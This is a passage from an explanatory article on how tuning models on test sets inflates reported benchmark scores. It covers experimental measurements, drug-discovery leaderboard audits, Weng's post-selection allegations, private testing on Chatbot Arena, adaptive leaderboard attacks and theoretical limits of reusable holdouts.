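For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, the average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned score. The largest ratio of inflation to standard deviation was 1.25, for DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-tuning distorts a result by no more than ordinary experimental variation does.

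This comparison makes the inflation look more harmless than it is. Run-to-run variation is about as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and it shrinks when researchers average over many runs. Inflation from test-tuning always raises the score, and averaging does not remove it. The average of 30 runs has less than a fifth of the standard deviation of a single run, so most of the inflation figures are several times the uncertainty in the average score. Run-to-run variation also includes chance differences in which examples end up in the test set. Competing models on a public benchmark share one test set, so part of this variation cancels in comparisons between them.

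The gain from tuning on the test set is better judged against the differences between models. On RTE, the top two models were 0.54 points apart when tuned on the validation set, but tuning the second on the test set raised its score by 1.57 points. The second model would therefore rank first if only its team tuned on the test set.

### Rankings when one model or every model is test-tuned

Fregonara and colleagues examined that case first. They ranked the eight architectures on each dataset by their average validation-tuned scores, then gave one architecture at a time its test-tuned score and left the other seven unchanged. In 18 of the 40 cases, the test-tuned architecture overtook at least one other. Five were already in first place, so about half of those that could rise did. On RTE, for instance, the language model BERT rose from fifth to third.

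Tuning all eight architectures on the test set hardly changed their average rankings. The top model stayed the same on all five datasets, and the whole order stayed the same on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and the two models had been less than a third of a point apart.

These are averages over 30 runs, each with a newly drawn test set, whereas a real benchmark has a single test set and researchers often report a single run. Within one run, tuning every architecture on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 pairs on average on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on MRPC, out of 28 possible pairs. Repeating the experiment with new data, and with validation tuning throughout, changed the ranking more, reversing 2.5 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on MRPC. A reversal does not show which of the two orders was right.

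### Whether test-tuned models can be compared with each other

Fregonara and colleagues do not want to make test-tuning normal practice. They argue that existing test-tuned results still have value when compared with one another, and that researchers who must compare a new model with such results could tune it the same way and say so openly. The argument depends on how evenly the inflation falls. If two models $a$ and $b$ have optimism $o_a$ and $o_b$, then

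$$\hat{A}(a) - \hat{A}(b) = \left[A(a) - A(b)\right] + \left[o_a - o_b\right]$$

If both models' scores are inflated by the same amount, however large, the difference between them does not change. The worse model scores higher only if its inflation exceeds the better model's by more than the real difference in performance.

In the 2026 experiments the inflation was fairly even across models, but it tended to be larger for weaker models on four of the five datasets, so test-tuning slightly narrowed the gaps between models. On RTE it was 1.26 points for the best model and 2.81 for the worst, a difference that did not matter because the two were more than 14 points apart. On CoLA, test-tuning added 0.20 points to the seventh-place model and 0.69 to the eighth-place model, which moved the eighth from 0.14 points behind the seventh to 0.36 points ahead.

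Cawley and Talbot had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2010. They found that the size of the bias depends on the learning method, and that biased evaluation favours the methods most prone to overfitting in model selection. In their comparison of the simple and flexible classifiers, for example, the version with more hyperparameters gained more from tuning on small samples. A study that uses a biased evaluation throughout is therefore not internally consistent, even with a caveat that its scores are too high.

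More recent data also show that inflation differs between methods. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 searches of 500 trials each. They estimate that, with 500 examples and a single validation split, accuracy is overstated on average by about 3 points for the elastic net, a linear method, and about 5 points for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. These figures are rough because the estimated difference between the methods pools accuracy with two other performance measures. But a two-point difference in overstatement, after the same number of trials on the same data, would decide which method looks better in many comparisons.

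The two conclusions are compatible if inflation is about the same for similar models but differs between kinds of model. Within each dataset, Fregonara and colleagues compared neural networks with each other, and tuned the same four or five hyperparameters over the same ranges for all of them. Many published comparisons, however, are between a new method and an older one of a different kind.

They also gave every architecture exactly 30 trials, whereas research teams run different numbers of trials. On RTE, the average inflation after 30 trials was 1.8 points. If inflation grows with the number of trials as the formula for the best of many models suggests, a team that tried three configurations would have gained about 0.7 points from it. A team that ran 30 trials would then have an unearned advantage of about one point, on top of any real improvement from its wider search. Three of the seven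 gaps between neighbouring models on RTE are smaller than that.

Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which is a mild way to reuse a test set. They drew each configuration without regard to earlier scores, so their experiments correspond to choosing from a fixed list and do not measure adaptive reuse. They say that adaptive methods could produce larger gaps, and that they chose random search because the cases of test-tuning they know of use independent configurations. They also ran one larger search, with 100 trials and 10,000 test examples for a single MNIST-1D network, and the inflation was again small relative to run-to-run variation.

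Automated search methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next may inflate the reported score more than random search does, while choosing a better model. Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn that compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, a method of this kind, on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation led to a larger gap between validation and test scores, and the part of the gap due to adaptation grew with the number of trials, but it also found slightly better models. In Schneider and colleagues' own analysis, Bayesian optimisation made overtuning slightly more likely but reduced its size by about a quarter.

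The CIFAR-10 results add little to the case for stable rankings. Most neighbouring architectures there differed by more than the inflation, so only one of the eight could overtake a rival even when it alone was tuned on the test set. With gaps that wide, the ranking would hardly change when all eight were tuned that way. The case therefore rests on the other four datasets, which all have small test sets and consist of image-like signals or English text. The experiments did not cover regression, in which the model predicts a quantity. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse there.

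The evidence therefore supports comparing test-tuned models when they are of a similar kind, had similar amounts of tuning and have clearly different scores. On a test set of several hundred examples, a difference of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better.

### A test-tuned model on drug-discovery leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, one entrant may tune on the test set while others do not. The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 leaderboards for predicting ADMET properties, which are how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. The test data are public, and entrants calculate and submit their own test scores under TDC's *Leaderboard Guidelines*.

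Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, built two versions of their own model for each leaderboard. For one, they selected the input features and then the hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. For the other, they made both selections on the test data. They compared both versions with the November 2025 leaderboards.

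The version not tuned on the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned version did so on 10 and came first on five. The table shows some of the changes. The first three measures have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. The last is an average error, so lower is better.

| Property predicted | Measure | Honest score | Honest rank | Test-tuned score | Test-tuned rank |
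|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
| Breakdown by liver microsomes | Rank correlation | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Ability to cause mutations | AUROC | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Solubility in water | Mean absolute error | 0.781 | 5 | 0.774 | 3 |

(AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

Reducing the solubility error by less than 1% was enough to gain two places, because the leading models' scores are so close. But test-tuning could not make a poor model competitive. On the leaderboard for bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, the model stayed in 21st place although its score rose. Three publicly available models appeared in the top three more often than the test-tuned one, on 13 to 17 leaderboards each. Koleiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the regular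 leaders rank highly mainly because they are better designed.

This procedure was more aggressive than the random search of Fregonara and colleagues because it selected features as well as hyperparameters and used Bayesian optimisation. The result comes from one research group's deliberate attempt with one family of models, so it shows how far test-tuning can move an entry but not how many entries have benefited.

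The audit did find two real entries that had accidentally been tuned on part of the test set. Both came from the same developer, whose code split the full dataset again at random before tuning, so the validation set contained some of the test molecules. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split and evaluated the models again, one fell from first place to third on its leaderboard, and the other from second to eighth.

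## Undisclosed selection in published results

The faulty split behind those two leaderboard entries was visible in the developer's code, but a published score alone doesn't show how the model was selected. An accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 test examples could come from the only model tested or, as in the earlier example, from the best of 100 models that are really 90% accurate. To correct the score, a reader needs to know how many models the authors tried, how much the scores varied and which data they used to choose. Papers often leave out at least one of these.

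### Reporting on the split used for selection

Withholding test labels can encourage this kind of selection. The organisers of ImageNet and GLUE keep their test labels secret, so many researchers use the public validation split both to tune their models and to report results. Fregonara and colleagues list examples from widely used code. The official example for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, scores the model on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation split "test" in its printed output.

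The language models on the list follow a similar pattern. BERT's developers chose the settings that did best on the development set. For the smaller GLUE tasks, they also restarted training several times and kept the best run. RoBERTa's developers kept the saved version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same split. Choosing a model this way is test-tuning only when the published score comes from the development set rather than from the test set with hidden labels.

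The likely inflation depends heavily on the size of the split. ImageNet's validation split has 50,000 images, so the best of 100 equally good, independent models with 80% accuracy would score about 0.45 points too high. The inflation is smaller for versions saved during a single training run, because they share most of their errors. But on a split of 300 examples, the best of five independent models with 70% accuracy would score about 3 points too high.

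Anyone can see the selection by reading this code, but not by reading a results table. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that developers tune on the test set because large models are expensive to train, and that these developers consider it fair to compare one test-tuned model with another.

### Weng's case against post-selection

The computer scientist Juyang Weng, then at Michigan State University, named the practice "post-selection using test sets" in 2021 and has campaigned against it since. Weng also develops a rival kind of neural network, the Developmental Network, and says it avoids the problem because developers train only one network.

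Weng (2024), in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, considers data split into separate fitting, validation and test sets. Developers fit several networks that differ in their initial weights or hyperparameters, score them all, and report only the "luckiest". Weng calls this post-selection using validation sets or post-selection using test sets, depending on which set they use to choose the network. He argues that an independent body should hold the test set. If the developers hold it, he sees no difference between the two kinds of post-selection and says that neither includes a real test.

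A program may rank the trained networks and keep the best one, or people may intervene to choose between them while a test is under way. Weng alleges that people chose between several versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, during its matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. His argument is that the organisers did not explicitly ban human interaction with the program. The lack of a ban would have made it possible for people to intervene, but it is not evidence that they did.

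Weng describes post-selection as two kinds of misconduct, hiding when developers leave out the results of the less successful networks, and cheating when they present the score they used for selection as a test score. In *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct* (2022), he wrote that these words describe what the developers did, and that he did not claim they meant to deceive. By 2024 he was alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had acted wilfully, because it kept publishing such results after he wrote to its executives.

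Weng invented a classifier called Pure-Guess Nearest Neighbor to show how misleading selection can be. It memorises the training examples and guesses the labels of the validation and test examples at random, repeating the guesses until all of them are right. Its reported error is zero, although it has learned nothing that would help with new examples.

To remedy this, he proposes that developers report the errors of all the networks they train. At a minimum, they should give the average, lowest and highest errors, the median and the two quartiles. In an earlier version of the proposal, he also asks them to score every network on a separate test set, including those that did badly in validation, and to report the share that passed validation and the computing resources used.

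### The allegations and the responses

In June 2021, Weng sent *Nature* a complaint, *Report to Nature about Research Misconducts via Post-Selections Using Test Sets* (2021), about 15 papers. They include two papers on AlphaGo and its successor, and a well-known review of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He asked the journal to make the authors report how all their networks had performed, and to retract any paper whose published result was considerably better than the average. In December he sent *Science* a similar complaint, *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015* (2021), whose revised version covers 16 articles.

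Weng's evidence against most of these papers is that they do not describe a selection stage. He argues that readers may therefore assume the authors selected on the test set. But a paper could also lack this description because its authors selected on a validation set or did not select at all.

Weng offers more specific evidence in a few cases. He cites a *Nature* paper that mentions 20 training runs in a figure caption, which shows that its authors trained several networks but not how they chose between them. He also says that Hinton acknowledged in an online discussion that the paper on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, reported the luckiest network. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show which data the authors used to choose it.

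What Weng calls direct evidence also comes from the AlexNet paper, which reports that a combination of seven networks had an error of 15.3% on the test set and 15.4% on the validation set. Weng thinks the lower test error makes it more likely that the authors selected on the test set. But with about 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The test error would be lower close to half the time even if nobody had selected on the test set.

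According to Weng, none of the authors who replied to *Nature*'s editor denied having a post-selection stage. This shows little, because choosing between networks on a validation set is normal practice. Weng also complained to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) about the research behind its 2018 Turing Award. He says the ACM's investigators raised the possibility of using cross-validation in future.

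In October 2022, Weng and his company, GENISAMA, sued Alphabet, the ACM, the US National Science Foundation and the publishers of *Nature* and *Science*. Their claims included negligence and breach of contract. In *Weng v. National Science Foundation et al* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether the allegations were true. Weng took the case to a federal appeals court. He has since pointed out that Alphabet did not deny his allegations in either court. However, motions to dismiss were still pending when the district court closed the case, so the lack of a denial is little evidence that the allegations are true.

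### What standard statistics supports

The central statistical claim, that the best score on a holdout is too high on average, is correct. Hongxiang Qiu, a biostatistician at Michigan State University, treated it formally in the February 2024 issue of the IEEE CDS Newsletters. Qiu proves, in much the same way as Ben-Haim, that the winner's reported score is on average at least as high as the population performance of $b$, the best model on the list. Qiu also shows that the two are equal on average only if $b$ always has the highest score or ties for it. If another model does better than $b$ on a few kinds of example, a holdout could by chance consist entirely of such examples, and $b$ would not have the top score. The bias is therefore zero only if one model does at least as well as every other on practically every example, which Qiu expects to be rare. Developers can often rule this out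 by finding a single validation example on which the winner did worse than another model.

Like Weng, Qiu recommends reporting the number of candidate models and all their validation errors, but adds that the proof does not show how large the bias is. The bias may shrink to zero as the data grow, and the union bound shows that it does for a fixed list of models.

Weng then makes a much stronger claim, which he calls the Lost Luck theorem. He says that the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on new data as every other network, and that the best estimate of that error is the average over all of them. His proof relies on the fact that the average of a list of numbers is the single value with the smallest mean squared distance from them. This makes the average a good guess for a network picked at random, but the developers picked the network with the best score,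 and that score is evidence about how good the network is.

Suppose a team trains ten networks to sort images into ten classes. One gets 90% right. The other nine were trained with a learning rate that was far too high, so they only guess and get 10%. The average is 18%. According to the theorem, the team should expect the best network to get 18% of new images right, but it would get about 90%.

If both the noise and the models' true performances are normally distributed, the best estimate for a model with score $s$, on a list with average $m$, is

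$$m + \lambda (s - m)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality. Weng's theorem is correct if $\lambda$ is 0, meaning that all the models are equally good. Taking the reported score at face value is correct if $\lambda$ is 1. In the earlier example where $\lambda$ was 0.53, Weng's estimate for the winner would be 1.8 points too low on average, and the reported score 1.6 points too high.

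Experiments by researchers sympathetic to Weng fit this explanation. Xiang Wu trained 30 networks to guide a simulated pedestrian, using the same hyperparameters but different random initial weights. On a separate test set, the network with the best validation score performed close to the average of all 30. In the May 2024 issue of the IEEE CDS Newsletters, Bardia Ardakanian describes a similar outcome with ten object-detection systems that differed only in the random initial weights of one component. The system that did best in validation was near the average on the test set and sometimes near the bottom. When networks differ only in their random initial weights, $\lambda$ may well be close to 0.

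Weng extends the theorem to hyperparameters, but the evidence is against this extension. In nearly half of Fregonara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the configuration that scored best of 30 on the validation set also scored best on the test set. If validation scores did not predict test performance, this would happen in only about one run in 30.

Another contributor to the May issue, Badal Gami, trained 20 networks to classify the severity of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The best validation score was 0.9185 out of 1. Gami gives the average as 0.8498 and treats the difference of 0.069 as the bias, but the averages listed for the 20 networks have a mean of 0.879, which would make the difference about 0.04. Some of that difference may reflect the best network's real quality, and without a separate test set Gami could not measure how much.

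These newsletters are not a balanced sample of opinion. Weng invited LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Alec Radford, a developer of OpenAI's early language models, to respond, and says none did. Most of the published replies agree with Weng. One objection, from Kalyanmoy Deb, appears only in Weng's quotations from a private exchange. Deb specializes in genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection. He said his group had evaluated its selected models on separate test data, and that choosing the best solution from a run was not cheating. Weng says he asked for the papers and did not receive them.

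### From a biased score to a claim about generalisation

Weng's most sweeping conclusion is that deep learning does not generalise to new data. Another of his papers, *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (2022), derives this from the absence of a test stage. But a missing or biased test leaves a model's performance uncertain, so it cannot establish that the performance is poor.

The bias is also limited when the list of models is fixed in advance. The largest number of networks that Weng cites from any paper is 10,000. If a team chose the best of 10,000 networks on 10,000 examples, the union bound would put its score within about 2.5 points of its population accuracy with 95% confidence. A score of 90% could therefore not come from guessing. The margin does not apply if the team uses early scores to design later networks, and Weng gives no measurement of how much that adds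 to the bias.

The guessing classifier does not close the gap in the argument, because it needs an impractically large number of attempts. Ardakanian points out that covering every possible set of answers to $p$ questions with $l$ options each takes $l^p$ networks, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 yes-or-no questions. On 10,000 questions with ten options each, the best of 10,000 random guessers would get only about 11% right.

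Weng also argues that nested cross-validation does not solve the problem, because his guessing classifier would still score perfectly. But nested cross-validation repeats the selection inside each round and keeps the outer test data separate. The classifier could score perfectly only by checking its guesses against that data, which the method forbids. Varma and Simon found that the method removed almost all the bias. They also tested their tuned classifiers on new artificial patients in 2006, which contradicts Weng's statement that, as far as he knew, Wu's 2024 experiment was the first in AI to give a selected model a new test.

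In his complaint to *Nature*, Weng said that the error rate of the luckiest network on MNIST's handwritten digits typically rises about tenfold on an unseen test set, but he cited no experiment. Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation on five other datasets, and the average was never more than 1.8 percentage points.

Weng's request for averages over seeds is reasonable for judging how well a training method works, because someone who trains a new network with the same method cannot count on a seed as lucky as the published network's. But anyone using the published network itself needs to know how that network performs on new data, and the results of the discarded networks matter less.

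### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test set. Visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. Even with new requests every day, a rating based on a finite number of votes is noisy, so a company that enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best rating gains from luck.

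In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena's operators let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a random sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

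The researchers also entered models of their own. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The first gap must be due to chance, since the copies were identical. The second may also reflect a real difference in quality.

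The rating of each identical copy had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, and all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good and equally noisy, the highest rating would have been just over 20 points too high. The researchers did not have the private ratings, so they could not measure how much Meta actually gained.

They used a simulation to estimate the possible gain, but the paper's results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. That part does not inflate the provider's rating, though it does come from an opportunity that other providers lacked. In a further simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its provider could test several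 versions and the rival could submit only one.

The Arena's operators publicly disputed the paper. How long any inflation lasts depends on how the operators treat the private votes. If they discard those votes and rate the released model only on new ones, the inflation from selection disappears. If they combine the two, the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. For example, if a version is chosen on 3,000 private votes and then receives 9,000 new ones, roughly a quarter of the initial inflation would remain.

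Private testing also gives companies more data, because they can collect the requests that visitors send to their models. When the researchers increased their private versions from one to three, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, which increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This advantage comes from training on data that resemble the test, and new votes would not remove it.

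Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they learned of the private testing in late 2024, after asking the operators why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few contests. Among other changes, they recommend publishing the rating of every version tested and limiting how many each company can test at once.

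## How repeated feedback lets models fit the test labels

A company that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes the best rating uses the scores only to choose among those versions. If developers also use scores to decide what to build next, even for one round, the inflation can grow much faster with the number of evaluations.

### Freedman's paradox

Freedman's 1983 demonstration involves one such round. An analyst fits a regression equation, drops the predictors that look unimportant, and refits it to the same data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a researcher who tries to explain blood pressure from hundreds of diet measurements and first picks out the foods that look promising.

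Freedman ran the simulation 10 times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times. Each dataset had 100 rows and 50 predictors, all random noise unrelated to the outcome. Alexej first fitted an equation with all 50 predictors. Its p-value, which is the probability of a fit at least this good if none of the predictors matters, averaged 0.50, as it should. Alexej then kept the predictors whose own p-values were below 0.25 and fitted the equation again. The average p-value fell to 0.011, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. About 12 of the 50 noise predictors pass such a filter by chance. Twelve predictors chosen in advance would have explained about 12% of the variation in the outcome, but the selected ones explained 31%.

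Selection distorts the individual estimates too. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a standard automatic selection procedure on datasets with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. In a second simulation, one predictor had a real but weak effect of 0.05. When the procedure selected it, the estimated effect averaged 0.168, because the predictor was usually selected only when chance had exaggerated its effect.

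The analyst fits only two equations, but depending on the noise, the second could have contained any of $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations of predictors. A correction for two tests would therefore hardly help. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe adaptive analysis as an implicit comparison among all the procedures the analyst would have run if the data had come out differently.

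### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how the same thing can happen in a machine-learning competition. Suppose the organisers keep $n$ yes-or-no labels secret and tell competitors what share of them each submission gets right. A competitor who knows nothing about the task can do the following:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above one half and discard the others.
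3. For each example, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

A random list gets each label right with probability one half. Its score therefore averages one half, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.79 percentage points for 4,000 labels. About half of the lists score above one half. The upper half of a normal distribution has an average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations above the centre, so the expected score of a kept list is

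$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

For 4,000 labels this is 50.63%, or about 25 more correct answers than expected by chance. The procedure treats every label the same way, so 50.63% is also the probability that a kept list is right about any particular label. One list gives almost no information about that label, but the competitor has about $k/2$ kept lists.

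The kept lists make their mistakes independently, because the competitor drew them separately and kept or discarded each one on its own score. For any one label, the number of correct votes exceeds a tie by $(k/2)/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{k/2}/2$. Dividing the first by the second gives $\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}$. The probability that the majority is right is therefore about

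$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + 0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The approximation on the right holds when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The gain comes from adding up many weak signals, since the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes and the noise only in proportion to its square root.

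With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, $\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}$ is 0.178, so the vote gets 57.1% of the scored labels right. The highest of 400 standard normal draws averages about 2.97, so the best single list would score only about 52.3%. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of submissions.

| Random submissions ($k$) | Best single list, 4,000 scored labels | Majority vote, 4,000 scored labels | Either one on new labels |
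|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

The vote has no advantage on new labels because those labels did not affect which lists the competitor kept. Blum and Hardt tested this with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The vote's public score became strongly inflated as submissions increased, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. The competitor does not need to know which labels count towards the public score.

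Rounding the scores gives little protection. Changing one answer at a time, as in the earlier example, requires scores accurate to one label in 4,000, and 400 such changes would raise a random list only to about 55%. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote still gains an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each reported score is within $1/\sqrt{n}$ (here 1.6 points) of the exact one. Kaggle's rounding was much finer than that, at five decimal places.

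A competitor can also do better than a simple majority. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* describes an attack that weights each list by its score. With yes-or-no labels, a list that scores below one half counts as votes for the opposite answers, so the competitor no longer has to discard half of the submissions. A similar calculation gives an accuracy of about $\Phi(\sqrt{k/n})$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, which is 62% for 400 submissions and 4,000 labels. With exact scores and carefully designed submissions, a competitor can work out every label using on the order of $n/\log n$ submissions, far fewer than $n$ when $n$ is large.

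### Why the error grows with k instead of log k

The competitor generates all the random lists before seeing a score, and only the final vote depends on the feedback. Yet the vote inflates the score about three times as much as the best single list does, and this ratio increases with the number of submissions.

The union bound explains the difference. Before submitting anything, the competitor could write down the majority vote for every possible set of kept lists. With 400 lists there are $2^{400}$ such sets. The scores then select one vote from this enormous fixed list, so the margin that covers them all is

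$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 2^k/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The numerator contains $\ln k$ for a fixed list of $k$ models but $\ln 2^k$, which is proportional to $k$, for the vote. With 4,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.5 points for 400 fixed models and 18.7 points for the vote. The vote's expected gain of 7.1 points is well within its margin but twice the margin for a fixed list.

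The two rates imply very different test set sizes. To be 95% confident that the scores of 400 models, all fixed in advance, are within one point of their true values, the organisers need about 48,000 labels. For 800 models, they need about 52,000. To keep the average gain of the simple vote to one point, they need about 203,000 labels for 400 submissions and 405,000 for 800.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a similar example outside competitions. An analyst has $n$ observations of $d$ attributes, each of which is noise with a population average of zero. The analyst flips the sign of every attribute whose sample average is negative, adds up all the attributes, and rescales the total to have the same variance as a single attribute. The expected sample average of this combination is $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, although its population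 average is zero. With 1,000 observations and 100 attributes, that is 0.25. The largest sample average of any single attribute, ignoring its sign, would be only about 0.09.

### A simulated climb in the Heritage Health Prize

Real competitors start from models that already work, and they can apply the vote only to the cases where those models are uncertain. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* suggests reading $n$ as the number of such cases. Suppose a model gets 3,000 of 4,000 labels right with certainty and can only guess the other 1,000, so it scores 87.5%. Randomising only those 1,000 answers over 400 submissions would raise accuracy on them from 50% to about 64%, and the public score to 91.0%, with no improvement on new data. This gain of 3.5 points is half that of the competitor who knew nothing, but it could move the competitor up many places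 on a crowded leaderboard.

Hardt simulated an attack of this kind on the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest that ran from 2011 to 2013 with a $3 million prize pool. Competitors predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The score was the root mean squared difference between log(1 + predicted stay) and log(1 + actual stay), so lower was better. Hardt's notebook *The Leaderboard Problem* describes the method, which starts from two existing sets of predictions. For each submission, the competitor picks every patient's prediction at random from one of the two sets. The competitor keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two originals, and then for each patient uses the set that most of the kept mixtures used.

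In the simulation, 700 submissions reduced the error from 0.4623 to 0.4519. On the contest's actual public leaderboard, that would have moved an entry from about 146th place to sixth. One team in the real contest made 671 submissions, so 700 is plausible. Reaching first place would have taken many more submissions. The attack would not have won any money, because Kaggle awarded the prizes based on a second, secret test set.

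Hardt did not have the contest's hidden answers, so the result depends on several assumptions. The notebook simulates answers for the 30% of the 70,943 test cases that counted towards the public score. Most simulated patients never go to hospital, and for the rest, the logarithm of one plus the length of stay is uniformly distributed. Hardt set the model's two parameters from benchmark scores that Kaggle published.

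The notebook treats 0.522, the published benchmark score for predicting no hospital stay for anyone, as an average, but it is the square root of one. As a result, about 9% of the simulated patients go to hospital, for up to 61 days. Squaring the score first gives about 18% and a maximum of about 8 days. It also reproduces Kaggle's published score for the best constant prediction, 0.486, whereas the notebook's parameters would give 0.697.

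The choice of starting predictions probably matters more. Hardt created both sets by adding separate random noise to the simulated answers, so one set is often much closer to the truth than the other for a given patient. Two real models trained on the same data would share many errors, so mixing their predictions would help less. Hardt notes that the improvement is small if the two sets are too similar. The simulation shows that a large climb in rank was plausible, but the exact ranks are only illustrative.

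### What any method of answering can guarantee

The vote exploits a leaderboard that reports the plain test score. Organisers could instead report something else, such as the score with random noise added, and theorists have studied the limits of any such method. In their setting, an analyst asks what share of the population has some property, such as being labelled correctly by a given model. Each answer is computed from $n$ examples and must fall within a fixed margin of the true share.

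If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, plain sample averages can accurately answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the sample size $n$. Dwork and colleagues show that if the questions are adaptive, plain averages can fail after a number of questions proportional to $n$. One round of adaptivity is enough, because the analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the answers to that many fixed questions, and can then ask a question whose answer on the dataset differs from its answer on the population.

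Adding noise to the answers raises the limit to roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions, and no computationally efficient method can do much better in general. A method is efficient if the time it takes to answer a question grows at most polynomially with the number of examples and the number of attributes that describe each one. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this bound to order $n^2$.

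Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population and works out which examples are in the method's sample. The analyst adapts a technique for tracing pirated films, in which a distributor gives every customer a slightly different copy so that a pirated version can be traced to whoever leaked it. The analyst designs questions whose answers differ slightly depending on which examples are in the sample. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, about $n^2$ questions identify one example, and the analyst repeats this almost $n$ times. Steinke and Ullman's scheme needs fewer questions, finding nearly all the examples within order $n^2$. Once the analyst knows the sample, they can easily find a question that the method will answer wrongly.

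The analyst also has to hide part of each question, because a method that could read the whole question might infer the correct answer without using the data. The analyst therefore encrypts the questions so that the method can evaluate them only on the examples it holds. This encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the results assume that such functions exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

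The results also require data with many attributes. If the examples greatly outnumber the possible combinations of attributes, the sample closely resembles the population, and answers computed from it are accurate for every question. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as an example of the opposite case, because they may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. When the number of attributes is of order $n^2$, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power, and the proof no longer needs encryption that such power could break.

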